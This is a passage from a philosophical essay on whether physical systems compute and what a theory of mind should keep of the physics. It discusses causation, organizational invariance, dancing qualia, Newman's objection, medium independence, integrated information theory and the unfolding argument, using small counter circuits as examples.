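Chalmers sets this approach aside because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it, and whether something has a mind should be objective. *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) is more optimistic. It starts from the practical use of physical systems for computing and looks for an algorithm that identifies the automaton a given system naturally implements.

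An account of physical computation would need causation even if it had a perfect test of naturalness. Suppose four tosses of a coin give heads, tails, heads, tails. Heads and tails are natural states, and they have come up in the order that Putnam's alternating automaton requires. But the coin has not run the automaton, because no toss influenced the next. The printed table of the counter also passes the test, since all its 0s have the same shape and its lines are in the right order.

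Requiring natural states thus excludes the rock but not the coin or the table, while requiring reliable causation excludes all three but not the clock with its contrived labels. A good account probably needs both conditions, because naturalness concerns what counts as a state and causation concerns how states are connected. Chalmers's suggestion of a uniform mechanism is a kind of naturalness condition on transitions. Theories that describe the world purely by its structure need a similar condition to answer the mathematician Max Newman's objection that any large enough collection can be given any structure.

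Meaning might also distinguish systems that compute from those that don't. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, argues that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because they have semantic properties, which rocks, stomachs and hurricanes lack. This excludes the rock but not the printed table, which has a meaning for anyone who can read it. Shagrir also treats implementation as a separate element of computation, so he doesn't offer meaning as a substitute for it. Chalmers objects to including meaning in the definition, because a Turing machine with randomly chosen rules may have no sensible interpretation, yet there must be a fact about what it takes to build one.

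### Who assigns the labels?

Lerchner (2026), in a Google DeepMind paper called *The Abstraction Fallacy*, revives Searle's deeper complaint. He argues that computation is a description that a conscious agent imposes on physical events, so it can't produce consciousness. Lerchner begins with the standard picture of implementation, in which a physical state p develops into p′, an abstract state A passes to A′, and a mapping f takes p to A and p′ to A′. The dispute is over where f comes from.

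A circuit can settle into a few stable voltages on its own. Lerchner calls this discretization and accepts that it is physical. Lerchner distinguishes it from alphabetization, which means treating a whole range of voltages as the same symbol from a finite set. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts, for example, is a real physical event but may count as no change in the computation. Lerchner holds that a "mapmaker", not physics, has to supply this alphabet, and that the mapmaker must already have experiences from which to form the concepts that the symbols stand for. On this account, computation depends on concepts, which depend on consciousness, which depends on physics.

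Lerchner supports this with the example of a device that steps through a sequence of voltages. Under different mappings, the sequence could be a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of stock prices, or noise. Lerchner aims the example at mechanistic accounts of computation, such as the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's, which identify computational states by how a mechanism processes them, without reference to meaning. Adding a causal requirement doesn't answer Lerchner, who accepts that each voltage causes the next but claims that the causation belongs to the voltages and not to the symbols.

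What a circuit computes depends partly on how we label its physical states. A counter with two flip-flops that goes through 00, 01, 10, 11 is counting up. If we swap the labels on both flip-flops, so that every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0, the sequence becomes 11, 10, 01, 00, and the counter is counting down. The circuit is physically the same under both labelings, so no experiment on it could determine whether it is really counting up or down.

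Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept this point but deny that it extends to everything computational. They divide the work of identifying a computation into three tiers:

- **Tier (i), labels.** Someone decides to call a high voltage 1. The choice is arbitrary, and it can't be mistaken.
- **Tier (ii), partition.** A theorist decides where the system ends, which variables describe it, and which interventions to consider. These are choices too, but they can be mistaken, because the interventions may not have the predicted effects.
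- **Tier (iii), grain.** Given those choices, the system's own transitions determine the level of detail that scores highest on some measure. One such measure is effective information, which captures how informative interventions on the present state are about the next one.

They then propose two criteria for any computational property that could matter to consciousness. Under C1, the property must stay the same under every relabelling that preserves the dynamics, just as a triangle's angles stay the same when someone swaps the x and y axes. Under C2, the system's variables must constrain one another, and this organization must show in how the system responds when someone changes a variable.

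Counting up fails C1, since swapping the labels turns it into counting down. Under either labeling, one flip-flop changes at every step and the other at every second step, so that pattern passes. But the counter would probably fail C2, because its right-hand bit affects its left-hand bit but never the reverse. The criteria are meant to pick out candidates for consciousness, so they require more than computation does.

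Ma and Kanai's example of success is a small Hopfield network, a set of interconnected units that settles into one of several stored patterns. The network returns to its pattern after a slight disturbance and moves to another after a large one. A lookup table could give the same outputs without this organization. A recording could reproduce the same sequence of states, but altering an intermediate state would not have the effects it has in the network.

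They answer Lerchner by distinguishing between identifying a state by what it does and giving it a name. Suppose an engineer says that the next transistor in a circuit responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts. A voltmeter could prove that claim wrong, but nothing could show that it is wrong to call both voltages 1. The reply is convincing within limits, because the circuit itself treats the two voltages alike and would do so even if nobody had ever thought of binary numbers. Lerchner's melody is a single sequence of states, which leaves open many questions that a mechanism's responses to intervention would settle.

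But Ma and Kanai concede that the facts at tier (iii) depend on the choices at tier (ii), and they offer no principle within the system that determines those choices. The measure used at tier (iii) also depends on which theory of consciousness one holds.

Percy thinks that causal definitions have removed most of the force of Searle's wall argument, because anyone who wanted to use WordStar on the wall would have to find new labels after every keystroke, and so would be doing the computing themselves. But Percy finds that these definitions still leave three choices open: where to draw the system's boundary, which of its features to treat as inputs and outputs, and what those inputs and outputs mean.

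Percy describes a device with two binary inputs and two outputs. One output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the other is 1 when both are. Someone who uses only the first output has an XOR gate, which performs the operation that updates the counter's left-hand bit. Someone who uses only the second has an AND gate, and someone who uses both has a machine that adds two one-digit binary numbers. Percy's example for boundaries is a laptop that displays a mathematical question, which a robot reads from the screen and answers aloud for a blind user. For that user, the relevant computation takes place in both the laptop and the robot, although someone else could reasonably treat the screen as the boundary.

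These choices are more than labelling, since each picks out real causal relations. For the same reason, Ma and Kanai's test doesn't decide between them. Interventions on the two-output device would confirm the XOR and AND descriptions equally well. Chalmers sees no harm in this. The computer on his desk implements many computations at once, and it is still an objective question whether it implements any particular one. He allows that a single machine could support two minds by running two suitable programs. But anyone proposing a theory of consciousness has to specify which of the many computations in a brain matter, or accept a mind for each one that qualifies. Dropping the causal requirement would make that choice harder, because still more descriptions of the same brain would be true.

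### Is causation part of carrying out a computation?

There is reason to doubt that philosophers added causation only to rule out rocks and walls. Chalmers did develop his account in reply to Putnam and Searle, and he stresses the conditions that the rock fails. But Putnam had already tried to show that his rock's transitions were causal before Chalmers replied. A causal requirement is also a poor way to rule out such cases, since a clock and a dial satisfy it.

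A better reason for requiring causation is what people ordinarily mean by computing. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, compares computing to following a recipe. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by Euclid's method, you divide the larger by the smaller and take the remainder. If the remainder is 0, the smaller number is the answer. Otherwise, you repeat with the smaller number and the remainder. On Rescorla's account, a physical system implements a computational model when the model describes it accurately, which mainly means that the system reliably conforms to such instructions. For example, a two-storey lift implements a simple automaton if, among other things, whenever someone pressed "up" while it was on the lower floor with its door closed, it would go to the upper floor with its door closed.

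Rescorla presents this as an alternative to Chalmers's theory, and his conditions don't mention causes. They require only that if the system were to enter a given state and receive a given input, it would go to the state that the instructions specify. Reliability may therefore be enough for physical computation, without a separate requirement of causation.

The example of a shadow suggests that a system can reliably go through the states of a computation without carrying it out. Suppose a lamp throws the shadow of the clockwork counter onto a wall, so that the shadows of the wheels go through the counter's four states as reliably as the wheels do. In a sense, a shadow in state 01 would even always go to 10 next, because it would be in 01 only if the wheels were. But if someone taped black paper to the wall to make the shadow read 11, the next movement of the wheels would be the same as before.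 The shadow only displays the wheels' computation, because its state has no effect on what happens next.

Rescorla leaves open how to interpret his conditionals. If they concern what would happen if someone set the system's state directly, they exclude the shadow, but they are then very close to a causal requirement. On theories that define causes by the effects of interventions, they are exactly that. If the shadow satisfies them, they don't distinguish doing a calculation from showing it. Either way, causation seems to be part of what "carrying out" means, apart from any worry about rocks. Schweizer's written sequence of tape states looks like the shadow in this respect, because it records an addition that the person with the pencil carried out. Schweizer can still call the record an implementation, but he then needs another word for what the person did.

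This justifies requiring causation for running a computation, but not treating it as part of the computation itself. Chalmers calls a computation "simply an abstract specification of causal organization", but he is describing it from within his theory of implementation. The meaning of "carrying out" also doesn't establish that a mind requires a computation to be carried out. Chalmers argues for that from a further claim, that mental properties are organizational invariants.

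## Is there a principled rule for which physical properties to keep?

To justify keeping causation but dropping mass, a rule must be acceptable to someone who doesn't already believe that minds need causation. Philosophers have proposed several rules, each with a different reason for ignoring what a system is made of.

### Organizational invariance

Chalmers proposes keeping a system's causal topology, which is the pattern of interaction among its parts, and dropping everything else. He lists the changes that preserve it, all of which an organizational invariant survives:

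- moving the system in space;
- stretching, distorting, expanding or contracting it;
- replacing a small part with one that does the same local job, such as a neuron with a silicon chip;
- replacing a causal link with one that preserves the same dependencies, such as a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one;
- any other change that leaves the pattern of interaction alone.

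The clockwork counter would still count if a clockmaker doubled its size, replaced one brass wheel with a flip-flop, and replaced the peg with an electromagnet.

Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane can have the same causal topology on the ground as in the air, but it only flies in the air. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Flying depends on height and digestion depends on chemistry, and causal topology includes neither. Chalmers claims that most mental properties are organizational invariants, except those that depend partly on the environment. Knowledge is an exception because nobody can know that a cup is on the table after it has gone.

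This explains why we can leave out mass, since a heavier wheel can still push the same neighbour at the same point in the cycle. It doesn't explain why causal topology should be the standard. We could define a "chemical invariant" as a property that survives every change that preserves a system's chemistry, and digestion would probably qualify. We could also define a "sequence invariant" as one that survives every change that preserves the order of a system's states. If minds were sequence invariants, a printed record of a machine's states would have a mind if the running machine did. So the definition needs an argument about which kind of invariant a mind is.

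Even if minds are organizational invariants, it doesn't follow that they need causation. An organizational invariant survives every change that preserves causal topology, but it may survive other changes too. For example, having four distinguishable states in a fixed order is an organizational invariant of the counter, and the printed table also has that property. The principle therefore implies that a mind needs nothing beyond causal topology, which answers people who think it also needs particular chemistry. Excluding the table requires showing that a mind needs at least causal topology, which the principle doesn't imply.

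The principle is also unclear about time. The distortions on the list are spatial, and Chalmers doesn't say there whether stretching a system in time is allowed. The last item seems to allow it, as long as the parts still affect one another in the same pattern. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) describes a system's organization by listing its components, the possible states of each, and how each component's state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. The word "previous" makes the order of states part of the definition, but the definition doesn't mention how long they last.

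### Dancing qualia

Chalmers gives a separate argument that conscious experience is an organizational invariant. It is a thought experiment about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. He begins by assuming the opposite of what he wants to establish:

1. Suppose that two systems have the same fine-grained organization and are in corresponding states, but have different experiences. One has a brain made of neurons and sees an apple as red. The other is made of silicon and sees it as blue.
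2. Imagine a series of systems between them, with 10 per cent of the neurons replaced by chips, then 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are too different for every step to be unnoticeable, so some pair of neighbours in the series must have noticeably different experiences.
3. Take the neighbour with more neurons. Next to the neural circuit that distinguishes the pair, install a silicon circuit that does the same job, with a switch that puts one or the other in control.
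4. Flipping the switch makes the first system almost identical to the second, so the apple should turn from red to blue. Flipping it back and forth should make the colours "dance".
5. The organization is the same in both positions of the switch, so the person carries on as usual and never judges that anything has changed.

Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change, so he rejects the assumption in step 1. He keeps the steps small because replacing half a brain at once might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a difference. He thinks the argument makes his principle plausible but doesn't prove it, and he intends the conclusion to hold under the actual laws of nature, not as a matter of logic.

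He also uses the thought experiment to decide how much of the physics a rule should keep. The molecules in a brain change constantly. If a change of material could alter experience, he sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should do so when these everyday changes do not, and he concludes that "the only place to draw a principled line is at the functional level". A biologist might answer that the line could also be drawn at living cells, since the everyday changes leave the brain made of them. A larger problem is that the thought experiment only tests rules that keep more of the physics than causal organization. Every system in it has the same causal organization, so it doesn't test what would happen to experience without that organization.

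The argument is weakest at the step about noticing. Chalmers treats noticing as a change in how the system functions, such as a new judgement or an urge to say that something is strange. But the set-up rules out any change in functioning, so the person would notice nothing whether or not the colours danced. He accepts that the experiment would be pointless, because everyone knows the subject would report a constant red. The conclusion therefore depends on the principle that a rational, attentive person can notice any large change in experience. Ordinary life supports this principle with cases where functioning changes too. When a traffic light changes from red to green, for example, the activity in a driver's eyes and brain also changes. For the argument to work, the principle must hold when functioning stays the same, and ordinary life provides no clear examples of that.

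Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient wants to cry out "I'm going totally blind" as chips replace their neurons, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could be this new wish, since the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway. This reply works if wishes and beliefs consist in how a system functions, which Searle doesn't have to grant. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) goes further, maintaining that Chalmers' reasoning equivocates and that nobody can close the resulting gap in the argument.

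In Chalmers's companion argument, fading qualia, chips gradually replace all of someone's neurons. If silicon can't support experience, then at some point the person should sincerely report seeing bright red while experiencing only a tepid pink. Chalmers considers it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* responds partly by appealing to vagueness in consciousness, the existence of borderline cases.

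In an earlier, shorter version of the dancing-qualia argument, Chalmers's crucial premise is that anyone whose experiences change can notice the change in a way that makes a causal difference. This premise already links experience to cause and effect. It is fair to use against someone who thinks minds are physical processes and disagrees only about what they must be made of, but someone who believes in timeless minds has no reason to accept it, because they already deny that an experience has to make a difference to anything.

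Chalmers acknowledges that the argument also has a gap concerning time. A circuit that runs much faster than the rest of a brain can't simply take over from a neural one. He can run the thought experiment on a slowed-down copy, but a change of speed alone might still alter experience. He answers that it would seem "quite arbitrary" if speed could invert qualia when nothing else could. He may well be right, but he is relying on his own judgement of which distinctions are arbitrary, and a principled rule was supposed to settle that.

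### Defining mental states by what they cause

For mental states such as belief, learning and perception, Chalmers relies on the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis's view, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism in general as the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. On this view, causation is part of what "pain" means, so we need no further reason to keep it.

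Lewis made the idea precise with a technique that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had devised in 1929 for scientific theories. Raatikainen, in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, describes how it works. We start with a small theory of pain made up of things that everybody knows:

Tissue damage causes pain. Pain causes wincing. Pain causes worry. Worry causes calls to the doctor.

We then divide the vocabulary into terms we want to define and terms we already understand. Here "pain" and "worry" are the terms to define. We replace them with variables and claim that something fits the resulting description. If C stands for "causes", the result is the Ramsey sentence

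∃X ∃Y [C(damage, X) ∧ C(X, wincing) ∧ C(X, Y) ∧ C(Y, calls)].

In words, there are states X and Y such that damage causes X, X causes both wincing and Y, and Y causes calls to the doctor. Pain is whatever state plays the role of X, which might be a pattern of nerve activity in a human and a circuit state in a robot. The sentence contains no mental words, so the definition isn't circular. It also doesn't specify what X and Y are made of, so the definition doesn't depend on their mass or chemistry.

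But C is still there. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's method removes the mental terms and keeps the terms for inputs and outputs. "Causes" stays for the same reason "wincing" does, because we put it among the terms we already understood. The method removes whichever terms we choose and gives no rule for choosing them.

It also leaves "causes" undefined. Raatikainen notes that Lewis and Armstrong formulated their functionalism before Lewis published his own theory of causation in 1973, and suggests that they may have tacitly relied on other ideas about causation, such as the regularity theory, which was still influential. On a simple version, one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first. Keeping causation would then mean keeping regular succession, which the shadow of the clockwork counter also has.

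Functionalists class "causes" as a term to keep because our everyday understanding of pain is full of causation. This reason doesn't depend on any theory of computation. If someone described a state that injuries never produced and that never made anyone do anything, most of us would doubt that they were talking about pain. But we also know that pain hurts, that it is usually felt in some part of the body, that it often begins within moments of an injury, and that it can last for hours. If a property's place in everyday understanding is enough reason to keep it, functionalists should keep duration along with causation. Those who drop duration need some other reason for treating the two differently.

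### Newman's objection

If we eliminated "causes" as well, we would face the objection that Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's view that our knowledge of the physical world is knowledge of its structure. Any large enough collection can have any structure, so a claim about pure structure contains almost no information.

The pain sentence shows how this happens. Suppose we replace C with a variable R, which can stand for any relation, and also replace damage, wincing and calls with the variables V, W and Z. If we require the five items to be different from one another, the sentence becomes

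∃R ∃V ∃W ∃X ∃Y ∃Z [R(V, X) ∧ R(X, W) ∧ R(X, Y) ∧ R(Y, Z)].

Suppose we number five spoons and let V be spoon 1, X spoon 2, W spoon 3, Y spoon 4 and Z spoon 5. In logic, a relation can be any set of ordered pairs, so we can let R be the set {(1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4), (4, 5)}. All four parts of the sentence are then true. The spoons don't have to touch, move or lie in any particular order. Any other five objects would work too, so the sentence that was meant to define pain is now true whenever at least five things exist.

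Eliminating fewer terms helps only a little. If we keep damage, wincing and calls but still let R be any relation, the sentence is true as long as those three things occur and two other things exist. Raatikainen distinguishes Newman's original problem, which arises when we eliminate every term, from a contemporary version, which arises when we eliminate only a theory's theoretical terms. He thinks the contemporary version is the one that threatens Lewis's followers. In his early papers, Lewis required that exactly one set of things fit the description. If R can be any relation, this requirement makes the sentence false instead of trivially true, because even five spoons can fill the five places in 120 ways.

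Newman's objection therefore gives us a reason to stop abstracting before we have dropped every relation. The objection applies just as well to a purely structural description of a crystal, so this reason has nothing to do with minds. It also works against someone who wants to drop too much, which neither of Chalmers's arguments does.

But Newman's objection only requires us to keep some definite relation, which doesn't have to be causation. If we replace C with "comes before", the sentence again makes a real claim, namely that something came after the damage and before the wincing. "Is printed directly above" would also work, and with that relation we could describe the printed table of the counter exactly.

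Lewis later added that terms can refer only to natural properties, which excludes gerrymandered collections like the spoons' four pairs. Raatikainen objects that naturalness is itself a theoretical notion, so the method should eliminate it like other theoretical terms. Treating naturalness as basic would exempt it, but he considers this an odd departure from the general approach. Even then, naturalness wouldn't single out causation, since being earlier than something seems as natural a relation as causing it.

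Pain is better defined by its causes and effects than by what comes before and after it. A cloud that passes overhead between an injury and a wince fits the second definition, but it isn't pain. However, we rule out the cloud because it didn't cause the wince, which we already assume pain does. This reason for preferring causation therefore presupposes that mental states are causes.

### Medium independence

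Another rule concerns computation in general rather than minds. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Justin Garson are associated with the idea that computation is medium independent, meaning that it depends on differences among states and not on the physical quantity that carries them. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley 2023) quotes Piccinini's definition. Vehicles, his term for the states a system processes, are medium independent if the rule for processing them is sensitive only to differences between their "spatiotemporal parts" along specific dimensions, and insensitive to their other physical properties. A logic gate, for instance, responds to whether a voltage is high or low, not to the colour of the wire.

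This provides a practical test for which properties to drop. An engineer can paint a wire or add weight to it and see whether the output changes. Mass can be dropped because it makes no difference to what the circuit does next. But the test can't be applied to causation, because it already relies on causes. Calling a gate sensitive to voltage means that changing the voltage would change the output. Nobody could remove all the causal connections from a circuit and then check whether this affected the output.

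Piccinini's definition includes time through the word "spatiotemporal", but it allows spatial order to replace temporal order. A circuit can receive the digits 110 on three wires at once, or on one wire over three ticks of a clock. The digits are ordered in space in the first case and in time in the second, but the string is the same. A critic can then ask why the steps of a computation can't also be ordered in space instead of time, as they are when someone prints the counter's states down a page.

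The natural answer is that a mechanism has to produce each step from the one before, and a page has no such mechanism. In *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence*, Piccinini compares his account with an earlier one by the philosopher John Haugeland. He says he avoids Haugeland's notion of a formal system because the only explanation of it he knows is in terms of computation, which would make the account circular. He instead emphasizes that computing systems are a special type of mechanism. That is reasonable in a theory of physical computation, but it means that the causal requirement comes from the reference to mechanisms, not from medium independence.

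Maley doubts that the definition separates computers from other machines. A cylinder lock opens when the ridges on a key have the right heights, whatever the key's colour or temperature. If we infer medium independence from what a mechanism responds to, then locks, lawn sprinklers and torque wrenches all compute. If we instead start from rules that don't refer to a medium, as the designer of a digital computer does, then brains would never count as computing, because they don't come with a definition of the rules they follow.

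Analog computers make the problem clearer. A digital thermometer represents 29 degrees with the numerals 2 and 9, while in Maley's example of an analog one, a column of liquid rises one centimetre for every degree. Analog computers calculate with magnitudes like this height. Some mechanical ones did arithmetic with differential gears, which cars also use to let the wheels on opposite sides turn at different speeds in a bend. The gears respond only to rotation in both machines, so medium independence can't explain why one computes and the other does not. Maley concludes that they differ in representation, since the rotation stands for a number only in the computer.

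Maley (2021) also argues, in *The Physicality of Representation*, that we can't describe an analog computer's representations separately from their physical implementation. The height of the column represents the temperature, so a description that left out the height would also leave out the representation. A defender of medium independence can reply that gears and voltages can both add, so addition doesn't depend on either. But this reply implies that the relevant physical quantity varies from one machine to another. In a machine that represented numbers by how long a signal lasted, it would be duration. We therefore can't use medium independence to rule out duration in advance.

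Piccinini also excludes some unwanted cases by requiring that a computing system have the function of computing, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, finds a tension between this requirement and medium independence. Such functions depend on what the vehicles are physically made of, but medium independence requires us to identify computations without reference to that. Medium independence is also in doubt for brains, because energy use strictly constrains nervous systems and *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024) argues that a medium-independent design is never the most energy-efficient way to process information.

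### Three kinds of functionalism

Whether these difficulties matter depends on how much a functionalist wants to abstract away. Schwitzgebel's *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* distinguishes three views that people often conflate. Bare functionalism is just the causal-role view of Lewis and Armstrong. Computational functionalism adds that the right computational structure is enough for consciousness. Digital computational functionalism adds that the relevant computation is digital.

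A bare functionalist can deny that a state is pain if it has no tendency to produce actual screaming, protest or avoidance. In the same way, a simulated poison that harms nobody isn't a poison, because a poison is roughly something that tends to sicken or kill people who swallow it. A bare functionalist can also hold that some of the causal relations that matter to a mind are not computational. A computational functionalist gives up both options and accepts any inputs and outputs that stand in the right computational relations.

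The charge of arbitrariness is weak against bare functionalists, because their standard included causation from the start and they never claimed that abstract structure was enough. As a result, though, they can't as easily infer that a digital computer running the right program would have a mind.

The charge has more force against the step to computational functionalism, where tissue damage becomes "input 1", screaming becomes "output 1", and it no longer matters what either is. A computational functionalist who replaces the causes and effects with labels needs a reason not to replace the causal relation too. Newman's objection is a good reason to keep some definite relation, but the reason for making it causation still has to come from bare functionalism, a view about what mental states do.

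Digital computation raises a similar question about time, because standard digital models replace continuous change with numbered steps. Chalmers allows that a theory could instead use differential equations in continuous time, and he thinks that whether to call this computation is largely a matter of terminology. He doubts that such a theory is needed, because brains are noisy and so mental processes are unlikely to depend on the tenth decimal place of any quantity. This is a good reason to ignore very fine detail, but it comes from facts about brains, not from the definition of computation. It doesn't justify ignoring larger differences in timing, such as a signal that arrives a second late.

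If the case for keeping causation rests on what minds do, it assumes that minds are causal, and critics will object to that. For some mental states, though, the assumption is hard to avoid. If past events did not help produce a supposed memory, and it could never affect what anyone thought or did, it is difficult to see what would make it a memory rather than a coincidence. The same is true of belief and perception. In these cases, a theorist who keeps causation is following what the words mean.

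Conscious experience is a harder case. Chalmers himself says that what makes something an experience is how it feels, not the role it performs. If he is right, the meaning of "experience" gives no reason to require causation, and anyone defending that requirement has to rely on the claim about noticing or find a new argument. It isn't enough to observe that every conscious creature we know of is a system of causes and effects, because they are also all made largely of carbon compounds and water, and computational functionalists don't consider that a requirement.

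## Should a theory of mind keep more of the physics?

Some theorists agree that it is arbitrary to stop at abstract causal structure, and conclude that a theory of mind should include more of the physics. Their proposals for what to include range from the wiring of the hardware to the chemistry that keeps cells alive. Each proposal needs a reason to include the physical properties it does and to stop there.

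### The causal structure of the hardware

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, starts from experience instead of computation. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) claim that every conceivable experience exists for itself, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders and has a structure. They then look for physical counterparts of these features. They hold that to exist physically is to have causal power, meaning the ability both to affect other things and to be affected by them. Because an experience exists for itself, they infer that its physical basis must have causal power over itself.

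A variant of the two-bit counter shows what the theory measures. An engineer could build a "ring" counter, in which the left-hand bit copies the right-hand bit and the right-hand bit takes the opposite value to the left-hand one:

- Ordinary counter: 00 → 01 → 10 → 11 → 00
- Ring counter: 00 → 01 → 11 → 10 → 00

If we number the states 0 to 3 in order of appearance, the two counters have the same transition diagram. IIT first asks how strongly a system's present state s determines its next state t. The measure is

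p(t | s) × log₂[p(t | s) / p(t)],

where p(t | s) is the probability that putting the system into s produces t, and p(t) is the average of that probability over all possible starting states. In both counters, 00 always leads to 01, and no other state does, so the result is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits. IIT makes a similar calculation for the previous state.

The counters differ when we cut the connections between their bits. In the ordinary counter, the left-hand bit has no influence on the right-hand bit, so cutting the connection in that direction loses nothing. IIT measures how unified a system is by the cut that loses the least information, so under IIT the ordinary counter has no integration and doesn't exist as a single thing. In the ring counter, each bit depends on the other. If we replace either connection with a coin toss, we lose one bit of information, so the ring has some integration.

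The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three larger counters, each of which could open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. Each has three binary units and moves through eight states as coins arrive. Their outputs and global state transitions are identical, but their wiring differs. Φ, the theory's measure of the quantity of consciousness, adds up the integrated information in a system's parts and the relations between them. When all three counters are in state 100, one has a Φ of 21.01 and another has a Φ of 3.64. In the third, unit A influences B and C but they don't influence A, so the counter splits into three separate entities with very low Φ. According to IIT, the three counters differ in consciousness even though they do the same thing.

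Chalmers's automata with parts also distinguish the ring from the ordinary counter, so this example alone does not count against him. He and the IIT theorists disagree about simulation. Suppose a laptop runs a program that stores the ring's two bits as variables. On Chalmers's account, the laptop can implement the ring's causal topology, because changing one variable would change the other in the right way. IIT's assessment depends on how the laptop's physical components affect one another.

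IIT describes causal structure using probabilistic automata, which ordinary computers can implement, and it considers systems at every level of description. Chalmers has therefore asked why the simulated network's Φ doesn't count. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), who report his question in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, answer that Φ stays low at every level because components such as a serial processor mediate every interaction between the simulated units. This may be right, but nobody can check it on a real laptop because, as Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge, a full analysis is possible only for idealized systems with a few units.

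IIT therefore restores the causal structure of the hardware, but not its mass, charge or chemistry. The calculation uses only a table of probabilities for what a system would do if someone put it into each of its possible states. Albantakis and colleagues say that intrinsic physical properties and laws of nature have no further role, because on their principle physical existence is nothing more than causal power.

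The same principle rules out experience in a printed table of the counter's states, without assuming that minds in particular are causes. An experience exists, whatever exists physically has causal power, and the lines of the table have no causal power over one another. This is an advantage over the arguments for organizational invariance, which don't exclude the table. But a Platonist, who thinks that numbers exist without causing anything, can reject the step from existence to causal power, and the dispute about minds then becomes a dispute about whether existence requires causal power.

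IIT also treats time differently from causation. Albantakis and colleagues deny that a flow from past to future is essential to experience, because we can conceive of experiences without it, and people reach such experiences through meditation, dreams or drugs. Their mathematics refers to previous and next states but doesn't require the state to change. In one of their five-unit networks, Φ is 22.26 when a certain unit is on and somewhat lower when it is off. Disabling the unit so that it can never turn on reduces Φ to 3.35, so even when the unit is off, its ability to turn on contributes to Φ. A network could thus be conscious while stuck in one state, provided its parts could still affect one another.

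Applying IIT to real matter requires choosing how to divide the matter into parts, how long a time step should be, and what counts as a state. Its rule is to use whichever combination gives the most integrated information (Φ). In principle, this settles the questions about boundaries that Percy raised against computational accounts. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are broadly sympathetic to the project, but they conclude in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. They think the theory would have to be reformulated in terms of continuous fields to fit current physics.

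### Unfolding a loop

IIT faces another objection even if its mathematics can be repaired. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue that theories identifying consciousness with causal structure are either false or outside science. They rely on the fact that a network without loops can reproduce the outputs of one with loops.

The ring counter is a small example. Let its starting state be the input and its state three steps later be the output. If it starts at 00, it goes through 01 and 11 and ends at 10. We can replace it with three pairs of gates in a row. In each pair, the left gate copies the incoming right bit, the right gate inverts the incoming left bit, and both pass their results to the next pair. Given 00, the first pair produces 01, the second 11 and the third 10. The row also gives the same output as the ring for the other three starting states,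 because each pair applies the ring's rule once.

As *Time consciousness* points out, unfolding adds layers in space but doesn't change the time at which the input arrives or the output leaves. If each pair takes as long as one step of the ring, both devices produce their outputs at the same moment. Like the printed table, the row sets out successive states side by side, but in the row each state causes the next. No part of the row influences its own future, so according to IIT it has no integration. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) states the general result that a strictly feed-forward system with Φ = 0 can perfectly emulate the input-output behaviour of any system with feedback and Φ above 0.

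The argument then goes as follows:

1. Scientists find out whether someone is conscious from what that person says and does.
2. A system with loops and its unfolded copy would say and do the same things.
3. According to a causal structure theory, the original is conscious and the copy is not.
4. If the copy's reports of experience are good evidence, they refute the theory. If they are not, the original's reports are no better, and no experiment can test the theory.

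Albantakis and colleagues accept the second and third steps. They say openly that an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does.

The argument is also a problem for theories other than IIT. The ring and the row have different causal topologies, so anyone who thinks that experience depends on internal organization, as Chalmers does, has to explain how we could tell which one has the right kind of organization. Only functionalists who consider nothing but inputs and outputs avoid the problem. *When philosophical nuance matters* notes that IIT allows consciousness in any material with the right abstract network, which may make it a form of functionalism. On that reading, the two sides disagree partly about how finely to describe a system's function.

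Critics have mostly attacked the first step. Researchers can measure brain activity as well as behaviour, and the activity of a looped network differs from that of its copy. If such measurements did not count as evidence, almost every theory of consciousness would be untestable, including theories the argument was meant to spare.

Another reply is that the copy is equivalent only under favourable conditions. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* says that unfolding a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds may take "supra-astronomical resources", and that such copies tend to diverge from the original when someone interferes with them. The ring and the row show how a copy can diverge. Starting from 00, both output 10 if nothing is broken. If the left-hand bit of the ring gets stuck at 0, the ring goes to 01 and stays there. If the left-hand gate of the row's second pair gets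 stuck at 0, the row outputs 11. One broken part affects every step of the ring but only one step of the row, so someone who could damage the parts could tell the devices apart.

In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) respond that IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable, which leaves consciousness with no effects. If so, we couldn't trust people's reports of their experiences, but IIT takes its axioms from such reports. Having no effects is also awkward for consciousness in a theory that equates existence with causal power. A defender can say that an experience is identical to a structure of causal powers, so it does have effects. But a system without the experience could have produced the same report.

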